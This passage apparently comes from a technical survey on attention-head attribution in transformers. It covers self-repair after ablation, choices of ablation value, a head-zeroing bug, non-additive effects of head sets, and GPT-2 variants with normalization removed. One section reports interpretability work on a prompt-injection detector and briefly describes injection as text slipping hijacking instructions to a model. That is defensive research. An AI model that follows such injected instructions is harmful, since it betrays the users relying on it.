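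The neurons that compensate for a removed head vary from token to token. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens studied. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Does the model react to the loss?

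Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain self-repair as a response to a missing signal. Several heads may be able to perform the same function, and the first one to do it also writes a signal marking it as done. If that head is removed, the signal is absent and a later head performs the function instead. In support, they found that backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But they had the impression that heads with more basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, are not repaired.

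Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no such reaction is needed to explain compensation, because the compensating components already oppose the answer in the unmodified model. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, setting one or two MLP neurons to the values they take on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

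Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activations gradually from one value to the other:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. At λ = 1 the neuron has its original value, at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, and at λ = 0 it favours neither. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the margin at several values of λ. The contributions roughly followed straight lines,

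E(λ) = own + γλ

and 68 of the 81 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component opposed the answer less as the core signal weakened.

A neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B shows how a shrinking negative contribution can look like self-repair. Its fitted contribution is −2.9 logits in the unmodified run, −1.8 when the core neurons are set to their midpoint, and −0.6 when they take the partner's values. The contribution counts against the right answer in all three cases and shrinks with the signal the neuron responds to. Comparing only the unmodified run with the midpoint would make this look like about 1.2 logits of self-repair.

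The evidence for a gradual response is stronger than for an exactly linear one. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the values in between fairly well, but slightly curved fits did better. The fits also use averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements, so a component that switched on abruptly at a different point for each pair could also produce a smooth average.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small's missing-name circuit, using L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads that come after these two followed a line, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. L10H7 also changed most in the table above.

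Normalization explained much less in the experiments with true and false statements, at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is consistent with the figure of 30%, because swapping one natural value for another need not shorten the stream as deletion does. In the missing-name circuit, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the normalization scales were frozen.

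Opposition between components is also common in intact newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer's output partly cancels the previous layer's in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. GPT-2, the model in which researchers have studied backup heads most closely, was one of the two exceptions, so it may be a poor guide to how strongly later layers compensate in other families.

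### What to put in the head's place

The same formula for λ gives a way to compare types of ablation. Setting a neuron's activation to some value v is equivalent to choosing

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero is four units below the midpoint, while the two natural values are each one unit from it. On the true statement, zero ablation corresponds to λ = −4, which pushes the neuron far past its value for "false". On the false statement, it corresponds to λ = +4, which makes the neuron's signal for the right answer four times as strong instead of removing it, as the experimenter intended to do.

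On average, mean ablation keeps a head's value between its two natural values, because the mean over a balanced set of prompts lies near the midpoint. But the mean still fell outside that range on 40% of the prompt pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9.

The measured effect also depends on which prompts are used for the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead of sentences from the task itself. Every task sentence repeats a name, so an average over the task would have preserved the information that some name is repeated, and the experiment would have missed the heads that supply it.

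Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much a head's measured effect can depend on what replaces its output. Head L5H5 helps GPT-2 small detect the repeated name. When they replaced each head's output with its output on a three-name sentence, L5H5 had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads. When they instead used the output from the same sentence with its two names swapped, L5H5 was not in the top 26. The swapped sentence still repeats a name in the same places, so the replacement hardly changes the information in the head's output.

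### Which number is the head's importance?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head that has a high score, but whose removal changes nothing, is irrelevant or is important but compensated for. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the score and the effect of removal measure different things. Someone tracing how the model produced this answer needs the score, while someone who wants to delete the head needs to know what the model would do without it. For example, L9H9 writes "Mary" into the output, but GPT-2 small can still produce that answer when the head is removed.

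Rushing and Nanda add that the distinction may matter less for finding the important heads than for measuring their effects, because a few heads are far more important than the rest. If one head has an effect of 2 logits and the next has 0.3, compensating for 70% of the first head's effect leaves 0.6, so it still ranks above the second. Compensating for 90% leaves 0.2, which reverses the order. As they acknowledge, the argument weakens when compensation is much greater for some heads than for others.

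In the missing-name circuit, head L9H9 ranks first by the effect of inserting its output into a run on a three-name sentence. It ranks only twelfth by the effect of replacing its output in the original run, where other components can compensate. The four backup heads that resemble name movers also fall, from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the agreement between these two rankings across all heads depended on the task and the replacement prompt. The rank correlation was 0.996 when a single word changed from singular to plural, 0.919 for the missing-name task with the names swapped, and 0.509 for that task with three new names. With three new names in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. Correlations over all heads somewhat overstate the disagreement, since most heads have effects near zero and their order hardly matters, but a ranking is supposed to find heads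 like L9H9.

Errors can be as unevenly distributed across components as importance is. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error in gradient-based estimates of patching effects. Those errors are in total slopes, not attribution scores, but the same concern applies because a method can be accurate for nearly every component and still misrank the most important ones.

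### Zeroing the wrong slice

A head's score can also disagree with its measured effect because of a bug. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for removing heads and found that it didn't remove any.

An attention layer in GPT-2 small multiplies its heads' stacked result vectors by W_O, and both the stack and the product have 768 entries. To remove head h, one should zero its 64 entries *before* the multiplication, so that the layer's output loses exactly o_h. The program zeroed 64 entries *after* the multiplication. With S_h as the operation that keeps those 64 entries and sets the others to zero, it removed

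S_h (W_O^1 r_1 + W_O^2 r_2 + … + W_O^12 r_12)

By this stage, every head has contributed to every entry of the output. "Removing head 0" therefore deleted the first 64 entries of the twelve heads' combined output and left head 0's contribution to the other entries in place.

The mistake is easy to make because both vectors have the same length and divide evenly into twelve slices. Checking the total doesn't reveal it, since the slices add up to the layer's full output (apart from any output bias) in both cases. A better check is to compute o_h from the weights and confirm that the layer's output changes by exactly −o_h when the head is removed.

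Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the correct and faulty effects was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists did not overlap either.

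Fixing the code left two other problems. GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5% of the time, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its accuracy. So Huang measured the log-probability of the right word instead. And the top five of 144 heads will look important on the prompts used to choose them, so Huang chose them on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability on the second half by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Removing a head chosen at random lowered it by 0.03, and removing a head from the same layers as the top five lowered it by 0.05.

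It is less certain whether the five heads are specific to copying. Removing them also hurt the model on simple addition. The excess effect on copying was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of five heads had an excess at least that large. With 500 prompts instead of 200, the excess shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets had one at least as large. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a head's output feeds into nearly everything the model computes afterwards.

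## Removing groups of heads: whether scores add up and rank heads correctly

Researchers who score heads usually want to find a set, such as the 12 or 50 heads that matter most for a task. If normalization is frozen and later layers' outputs don't change, removing a set H of heads should lower the margin by the sum of their attribution scores, Σ_{h∈H} a_h.

This prediction can be wrong about the size of the effect, its sign, or the ranking of heads and sets, and an error in one doesn't imply an error in the others. If removing any set has exactly half the effect its scores predict, every size is wrong by a factor of two, but every sign and the whole ranking are right. When a score is small, the prediction can be off by only a fraction of a logit and still have the wrong sign.

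### A bound that rests on an assumption

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) compares summed scores with the measured effects of whole sets of heads in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Each prompt contains 200 letters, a mixture of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and an instruction to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word is right, so the margin is the logit of "various" minus that of "successful". The count effect, D, is the change in the average margin when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

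For each head h, the difference is the average of w · o_h at the last position with 150 Bs minus the average with 50 Bs. F(H) is the sum of these differences over a set H of heads.

They then changed all the heads in the set at once, only at the last position, in two ways. Removal sets the heads' outputs to zero, and N(H) is how much the count effect falls. Patching replaces the heads' outputs with their averages at the other count, and P(H) is how much of the count effect this reproduces. If the scores were perfect, N(H) and P(H) would both equal F(H).

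To compare them, write the margin on a prompt x after removal as

m_removed(x) = m(x) − Σ_{h∈H} w · o_h(x) + ξ(x)

The residual ξ(x) is whatever the sum of scores gets wrong on that prompt. Averaging at each count and subtracting gives

N(H) = F(H) − (mean ξ with 150 Bs − mean ξ with 50 Bs)

Patching gives a similar equation with its own residual. Let ε(H) be a number that is at least as large as the bracket and as the average patching residuals in both directions. Then

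|N(H) − F(H)| ≤ ε(H) and |P(H) − F(H)| ≤ ε(H)

This is the theorem, and the lines above are essentially its whole proof. It holds for any model because ξ is defined as the error. The important condition is that ε is small, which the theorem assumes but does not prove. Li and colleagues state explicitly that a small ε does not follow from head outputs adding up in the residual stream.

The bound is still useful for relating size, sign and ranking. The predicted size is off by at most ε, so the predicted sign is right whenever |F(H)| is larger than ε. Two sets are ranked correctly whenever their predictions differ by more than the sum of their two ε's. A set with a large summed score can therefore have a reliable sign even if its predicted size is only roughly right, while two sets with similar sums can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

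The error is at most ε/|D| as a fraction of the count effect, so weak effects are hard to predict. The count effect was 0.239 logits when all the Bs came first and 3.184 logits when the letters were shuffled. An ε of 0.1 would be 42% of the first effect and 3% of the second.

There is also reason to expect a large ε in this experiment, because Li and colleagues don't divide their scores by the final normalization scale ρ. Suppose F(H) is 2, ρ is 4 on every prompt, and there are no other errors. Removing the set then lowers the count effect by 0.5, so ε has to be at least 1.5, three times the effect itself, even though the scores would still rank the sets perfectly.

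### Correlations over 500 sets

Li and colleagues sampled 500 sets of heads for each of four orderings of the letters and correlated F(H) with the measured effects, but they did not estimate ε.

| Ordering | Count effect (logits) | Correlation with removal | Patching into 50-B prompts | Patching into 150-B prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.239 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.884 |
| Cs first | 1.965 | 0.875 | 0.782 | 0.816 |
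| Alternating | 1.659 | 0.908 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Shuffled | 3.184 | 0.841 | 0.755 | 0.793 |

A straight line through the scores would explain 71% to 85% of the variation in measured effects for removal and 57% to 78% for patching, based on the squared correlations. Rank correlations were slightly higher than the ordinary correlations, at 0.865 to 0.941 for removal, so the scores order sets quite well. But multiplying every score by four would leave the correlations unchanged, so these figures don't show that the scores are the right size. They also cover only what heads write at the last position.

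A high correlation can also come from very few heads. With the Bs first, removing head L10H2 alone eliminated 90.6% of the count effect. If only some of the sampled sets contain a head like that, its presence or absence predicts much of the variation between sets, even if the scores describe the other 383 heads badly.

Results from the same ordering suggest that the effects don't add. Li and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a single head there, and the results differ slightly, so the rules must have picked three different heads. Removing any one of these heads eliminated at least 86% of the count effect, and the three individual effects add up to about 2.7 times the whole count effect. Heads in series would behave like this. Removing all three together would settle whether their effects add, but Li and colleagues don't report that experiment.

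### When adding a head lowers the score

Li and colleagues judge a set by a joint score, the average of how well removal works and how well patching works. The removal part is

1 − |D_removed| / |D|

which is 1 if the count effect disappears and 0 if nothing changes. The patching part has the same form. They took two pools of eight heads for each ordering, tested all 256 subsets of each pool, and looked at every case where one subset has one head more than another. Adding the head *lowered* the joint score in 17% to 31% of cases, depending on the ordering.

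This can happen even if the heads don't interact, because the score penalizes overshooting. Suppose D is 1 and each of three heads contributes 0.5, with no interaction. Removing two of them brings the count effect to zero, for a perfect removal score of 1. Removing the third brings it to −0.5, and the score drops to 0.5. Adding a head that opposes the count effect to the removed set can also lower the score. The 17% to 31% therefore shows that removing more heads doesn't always improve the score, but not how far the effects are from additive.

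### Choosing heads by score or by search

One can also search for a good set of heads directly instead of taking those with the highest scores. Li and colleagues kept the half of the heads with the largest absolute scores, narrowed these to 48 by testing each head individually, and then built a set by repeatedly adding the head that most improved the joint score. This takes interactions between heads into account but requires many more runs. The next table compares the resulting set with the same number of heads taken from the top of the score ranking.

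| Ordering | Heads | Search: removal / patching | Highest scores: removal / patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 |
| Shuffled | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 |

Ranking heads by score was slightly better than the search for removal in all four orderings. The search was better for patching, which makes sense because it optimized both removal and patching. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed between 2% and 7% of the count effect. Ranking heads by the measured effect of patching each one alone gave a lower combined result than ranking by score in every ordering, and choosing the heads that write the longest vectors was much worse.

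The scores rank heads well here, although nobody has shown that their sizes are right. The comparison favours the scores somewhat, since the search could only choose from heads that already had large scores. A head that acts entirely through later layers could be missing from both the set chosen by score and the set chosen by the search.

A reliable ranking also requires enough prompts. Li and colleagues proved a separate bound for this that treats the scores as noisy measurements. If the difference between a head's scores on two matched prompts has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100 independent pairs are enough to estimate the difference for all 384 heads to within 0.044 with 95% probability. When all the estimates are that accurate, a shortlist is certain to be right if the heads on either side of the cutoff differ by more than 0.088. Running the same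 prompt many times doesn't help, and three of the four orderings have only one possible prompt for each count. The bound covers only the ranking by score, which may differ from the ranking by effect.

Removing the selected heads also lowered accuracy on a second task, which used ordinary language. The model read 16 reports such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed" and answered whether more of them indicated one state than the other. Its accuracy was 77.2% before any heads were removed. Removing eight heads that the search had selected on letter prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing eight heads selected on the reports lowered it by 15.2 points, and removing random heads lowered it by 0.8. Both tasks use the direction from "no" to "yes", so the shared heads may weigh evidence or may only write the answer.

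Li and colleagues instead kept the heads for "various" and "successful" and measured 256 random pairs of words. Only 6% of the combinations of word pair and ordering reached both a removal score of 0.85 and a patching score of 0.70. A ranking of heads along one direction is therefore a poor guide to the ranking along another.

### Finding an answer in a long text

Gema and colleagues tested rankings in larger models on questions whose answers share no words with the relevant passage. For example, if a model has to answer "Yuki" using a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower, a head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write towards "Yuki". Rankings based on attention measure only where a head reads, so they can miss such a head or rank it below one that reads the same words but writes nothing useful.

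Their score, LOCOS (Logit-Contribution Scoring), adds up what the head writes towards the answer from the tokens of the relevant passage and subtracts what it writes from an average stretch of the remaining text of the same length. In an illustrative example, a head writes 4.7 towards the answer from a 12-token passage and 58.3 from the other 2,988 tokens. LOCOS scales the 58.3 by 12/2988 to get 0.23, then subtracts this from 4.7 to give the head a score of 4.47. The ordinary projection of the head's output would be the sum of the two contributions, 63. LOCOS scores therefore don't add up to the logit, and only their ranking can be tested.

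Gema and colleagues removed the top 50 heads from Qwen3-8B under several rankings and measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ranking | Overlap after removing 50 heads |
|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention to the passage, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Attention to a token the model then copies, measured on literal questions | 0.292 |
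| The same, measured on the non-literal questions | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402. After the same removal of LOCOS heads, the model could still recall facts and do simple arithmetic, so the collapse wasn't a general breakdown.

The table also shows that projection onto the answer explains only part of the advantage. Comparing the passage with the rest of the text lowers the overlap from 0.292 to 0.148 without using the heads' outputs. The two rankings that use this comparison were about equally good in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The attention version was better in Gemma-3-27B, where removing its top 20 heads left an overlap of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

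Gema and colleagues "removed" heads in an unusual way, by replacing each head's query with a fixed average at every token position. The head then spread its attention almost evenly instead of selectively, but it still wrote to the residual stream. The change also affects positions before the answer, which the score doesn't cover. This is another reason the experiment can't show whether the size of a score is right.

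One could object that the result is circular, because removing heads that write towards an answer must make the answer less likely. To address this, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores and found little effect. They describe these heads as writing strongly towards the answer from text outside the relevant passage. But a head that writes against the answer from the relevant passage also gets a negative score, and removing it should not make the answer less likely. Choosing heads with a large positive total would make the control more convincing.

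The ranking of individual heads is less certain than the effect of the group. Two of the ten heads with the highest LOCOS scores in Qwen3-8B were also among the ten with the largest effects when patched one at a time, as were three of the ten in Gemma-3-12B. Two random lists of ten would usually share none, so the methods agree to some extent. Both methods also placed most of their top heads in the upper layers. Gema and colleagues conclude that their top heads should be read as a group that matters collectively. Self-repair could explain part of the disagreement between the methods.

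### Are the errors linear?

Gema and colleagues list three sources of error in a direct projection: the final normalization, later attention layers, and later MLPs. They describe the first two as linear in the head's output. If so, a learned linear map could in principle correct the errors from those two sources, but not those from the MLPs.

If a head's effect were linear, doubling the head and removing it would change the margin by equal and opposite amounts. The final normalization makes these amounts unequal. In the earlier worked example, removing the head with a score of 1 lowered the margin by 0.71, while doubling it raised the margin by 0.20. Gema and colleagues call the normalization nonlinear when they derive their score. Treating it as linear is reasonable for small changes, but not for removing 50 heads.

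Later attention is linear only while its weights stay fixed. In the earlier example with "Mary", removing a head lowered an attention weight from 0.99 to 0.20, while a linear estimate predicted 0.93. Even if the weights are held fixed within each prompt, one map per layer isn't enough, because the weights differ between prompts. Suppose a later head copies an earlier head's output with a weight of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a full copy adds 1 logit. The true contributions are then 0.9 and 0.1 logits. If the earlier head writes the same vector on both prompts, a fixed map assigns the same value to both. The best single value is 0.5, the average, which is off by 0.4 logits on each prompt.

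Gema and colleagues applied a learned linear correction, called a *tuned lens*, to each layer of Gemma-3-27B, training it to estimate the final logits from that layer's residual stream. Attention had ranked this model's heads better than the uncorrected scores had, and the corrected scores closed much of that gap when many heads were removed. But when only the first few heads were removed, those chosen by the uncorrected scores did more damage than those chosen by the corrected ones. The lens also raised the ranking of two heads in layer 11 that the uncorrected scores had ranked low. A linear correction can therefore improve the ranking in one place and make it worse in another, which would be surprising if most of the error were linear.

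### Weighting scores by a head's share

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) propose a score that also takes into account how much of the residual stream a head supplies. They studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, text that tries to hijack a language model by slipping it instructions. Their influence score for a head is

S_h = (w · o_h) × (head's share of its layer) × (layer's share of the stream)

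where w points from "benign" to "injection". The shares are never negative, so the weighting can't change a score's sign. It does change sizes and rankings, and the weighted scores no longer add up to the margin.

One experiment tested whether the weighting helps by removing six heads under each of three rules and running the classifier on 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. It was done once with heads that dominate on attacks the classifier correctly detected, and once with heads that dominate on benign prompts it correctly passed. Before any removal, the classifier's F1, a measure of detection quality between 0 and 1, was about 0.91.

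| Heads dominant for | Selection rule | Fall in F1 | Additional attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Influence score | 0.014 | 257 |
| Attacks | Projection only | 0.009 | 161 |
| Attacks | Share only | 0.007 | 117 |
| Benign prompts | Influence score | 0.009 | 138 |
| Benign prompts | Projection only | 0.015 | 273 |
| Benign prompts | Share only | 0.009 | 130 |

For the first group, removing the heads chosen by the influence score did the most damage. For the second, removing those chosen by the plain projection did. The largest difference between two rules within a group is 143 attacks out of about 10,000, so no rule is clearly better. Removing the heads chosen for their role in passing benign prompts mostly affected the detection of attacks. The number of benign prompts the classifier passed changed by fewer than 50 out of about 20,000. Bouger and colleagues suggest that other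 heads compensate for the removed ones.

They argue that their shares remain valid in a model with normalization, because normalization affects all contributions to a given example in a comparable way. This is true of dividing by ρ, which all heads share, but not of the learned gain, which rescales each entry differently. They measure a head's closeness to the stream r by

closeness = max( Σ_i |r_i| − Σ_i |o_i − r_i|, 0 )

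and turn this into a share by dividing by the total for all components. Take a stream with two entries, r = (2, 2), to which head A contributes (1.5, 0) and head B contributes (0, 1). Their closeness is 1.5 and 1, so A has the larger share. Now apply a gain of 0.5 to the first entry and 2 to the second. The stream becomes (1, 4), and the two contributions become (0.75, 0) and (0, 2). Closeness is now 0.75 for A and 2 for B, so the order has reversed.

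Normalization also changes the effect of removing a head by different amounts for different heads. A head whose output points along the residual stream loses more of its effect than one whose output is perpendicular to it, as the correction k_h m showed. And in transformers that normalize the residual stream itself after every layer, as the original 2017 design does, an early head's output goes through many more normalizations than a late one's. We don't know how much this matters for this classifier, because Bouger and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with and without normalization.

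### How well any additive score could do

All these experiments start from scores and test whether they predict the effects of removal. One can also start from the effects and test whether *any* set of additive numbers would predict them. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten models that answer questions about pictures, on the task of naming the main object in an image.

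Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit in 80% of cases. So they blocked many heads at once, over and over with different combinations, and fitted a linear regression:

predicted output = b + Σ_h θ_h x_h

Here x_h is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The output is the answer's logit minus the average logit, rescaled to be 0 with all heads blocked and 1 with all heads intact. Blocking a head replaces only what it reads from the image, so the head can still pass on information from the text.

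The regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model, and the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.88. For a given collection of blocked sets, least squares finds the additive prediction with the smallest squared error. Attribution scores are one possible choice of the coefficients θ, so their squared error on the same data can't be smaller.

Heads can be redundant even when an additive model explains 77% of the variance. Suppose two heads carry the same information and either one is enough, so the output is 1 unless both are blocked.

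| Heads intact | Actual output | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the regression gives each head a coefficient of 0.5 and explains 67% of the variance. But the two heads are completely redundant, so blocking either one alone has no effect.

Kim and colleagues detected this redundancy with a second measurement. Starting with no heads, they added those with the largest coefficients and counted how many it took to bring the output above 0.8. They also counted how many of the same heads they had to block, starting from the intact model, to bring the output below 0.2. The second count was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. If the effects were exactly additive, the two counts would be equal, because a set of heads that supplies 0.8 of the output would leave 0.2 when blocked.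 In the two-head example, either head alone produces the full output, so one has to block both to remove it.

Ranking heads by their regression coefficients nevertheless reached either threshold with fewer heads than ranking them by attention to the image, by the effect of blocking each head singly, or at random. The coefficients average each head's effect over many combinations of blocked heads, so a redundant head gets credit for the cases where its substitute is also blocked.

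### Gradient estimates in a 70-billion-parameter model

Regression and single-head patching both take many runs for every input. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, would be more convenient in a very large model if it gave the same answer. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) checked whether it does in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The model had to continue abstract patterns, such as answering B after AAABAAA, with words or symbols in place of the letters.

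One study inserted each head's average output from intact prompts into prompts with a scrambled pattern and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Gradient-based estimates of these effects had a correlation of 0.983 with the measured values, and the two lists of the top 20 heads had 19 in common. In the robot-control model, by contrast, the two methods showed no significant correlation. The linear estimate may work so well in the first case because one head among 5,120 changes the residual stream very little. Averaging over many prompts also removes some of the error.

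The correlation supports the ranking and, up to a common factor, the sizes of the larger effects. It is weaker evidence about heads with small effects, because they have little influence on it. Unlike attribution scores, the estimates also include the response of later layers. The comparison treats heads one at a time, so it doesn't show whether the effects of several heads add up.

Pinier and colleagues also removed heads in groups. In Llama-3.1-70B, they removed heads in order of their patching effects. Removing 125 heads, about 2.4% of the total, lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. They repeated the experiment in 16 other models, ranking heads by gradient estimates. On average over all 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number at random.

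Ranking heads by attention also did badly here. Many heads attend to the symbol that appears only once in the pattern, which in five of the eight patterns is also the answer. Removing 800 such heads from Llama-3.1-70B left an accuracy of 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically left less than 50%. The random sets were not matched by layer, so they may have included more heads from layers where removing any head is harmful. Still, a head can attend directly to the answer and contribute almost nothing to the model's choice of it.

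## Models with normalization removed

The final normalization makes a head's attribution score differ from its direct effect. One remedy is to change the model so that it no longer computes a scale from the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and then tested attribution methods on the converted models.

### Replacing the scale one layer at a time

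They replaced each LayerNorm with

FakeLN(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ̄ + b

where σ̄ is a constant, the average of σ over the tokens in recent training batches. What remains folds into the neighbouring weights.

Fixing the scale at σ̄ is a bigger change than freezing normalization, because σ̄ is the same for every input and position, which changes what the model computes. In the precursor to this work, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) found that making all the scales in GPT-2 small constant at once broke the model beyond repair. The loss became undefined or stayed well above 20, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens.

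Heimersheim disabled one normalization at a time while continuing to train the model, and Baroni and colleagues did the same. They split the normalization before each attention layer into one for queries and keys and one for values, which made training more stable. With this split, GPT-2 small required 37 removals. The first MLP's normalization was removed at training step 20, and the other MLPs' followed at intervals of two steps. Next came those for queries and keys, then those for values, and the final normalization was removed at step 104. Training continued to step 300, for a total of about 157 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The process took 1.5 GPU-hours for GPT-2 small and 26 for GPT-2 XL.

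Positions with unusually long stream vectors cause trouble. Normalization hides their length from later layers, but with a constant scale, a vector eight times longer than average enters the next layer eight times too strong. In GPT-2 this affects the first token and the marker for the end of a text. Heimersheim gave these positions their own constant and withdrew it late in training. Baroni and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss,

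L_aux = λ · average of (σ_s − σ̂)²

where σ_s is the scale of the stream at position s just before the final normalization, and σ̂ is the average scale over ordinary positions. The average in L_aux includes the exceptional positions, so training pulls their scale towards the ordinary one. An early version without this loss worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models.

### The cost in loss

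As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its normalization in place. The table compares the two versions on held-out text from OpenWebText and on a filtered version of The Pile.

| Model | Control, OpenWebText | Normalization removed, OpenWebText | Increase, OpenWebText | Increase, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
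| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so an increase of 0.067 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to correct tokens falls by about 6.5%. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 is comparable to the effect of shrinking GPT-2 small from 117 to 93 million parameters.

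These averages leave out rare but very large losses. On the unfiltered Pile, the converted GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130, although its median was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three of 10,000 sequences caused the high mean. They contain tokens, such as tabs, that OpenWebText lacks, and the loss on some single tokens exceeded a million. The original model can't produce losses this large because its final normalization limits the margin to √d · |w|, whereas the constant scale that replaces it sets no limit.

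### The 49% error

To test attribution scores, Baroni and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. For every head, they computed its score for the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the head's direct effect, with the final normalization recomputed. Their error measure is

error = average |score − direct effect| / average |direct effect|

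| Model | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Normalization removed | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The first two intervals overlap too much to show that fine-tuning made the scores worse, but fine-tuning alone clearly didn't fix them. The zero follows algebraically because, with a constant scale, subtracting o_h from the stream lowers the logit by exactly the head's score. Rescaling the head by any gain 1 + β then has a direct effect of exactly βa_h, so the slope needs no correction.

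The 49% is a ratio of two averages, so it isn't the error of a typical head. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 1 and a score of 1.2, while nine others each have an effect of 0.05 and a score of 0.1. The errors add up to 0.65 and the effects to 1.45, so the ratio is 45%, but the score of the only important head is off by 20%. The same ratio could arise if the important heads had the least accurate scores.

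It also describes single logits instead of margins, and the two can have very different errors. Let z be the token's logit, a the head's score for it, and ρ′ the normalization scale after the head is gone. Leaving out the constant bias term,

score − direct effect = (ρ/ρ′ − 1)(z − a)

The error is proportional to the logit that remains, including any amount shared by all tokens, which has no effect on the softmax. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15.5 and the wrong one 12.5, and a head adds 0.5 to the right answer only. If removing the head shrinks the scale by a factor of 1.02, the right answer's logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5, but the margin between the two answers falls by 0.45 instead of 0.5. The 49% could therefore overstate the error for margins. It could also understate it, because a head's scores for two tokens may nearly cancel in the margin.

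The error measures only how well the decomposition captures a head's direct effect on the output. In the converted model, a first-layer head therefore has an error of 0% even if almost all its influence passes through later layers. Removing a head still changes the inputs to later heads and MLPs. Removing normalization eliminates the self-repair that normalization causes, but other self-repair remains.

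A researcher who wants only one head's exact direct effect doesn't need a converted model, because they can recompute the final normalization in the original with little extra computation. Conversion also makes exact direct effects additive, so the direct effect of removing any set of heads is the sum of their scores. In the original model, two heads that both change ρ interact through it.

### The greater-than comparison

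Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found projections more trustworthy in an older study of GPT-2 small, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after which the model gives more probability to numbers above 32. They multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which years it raised or lowered.

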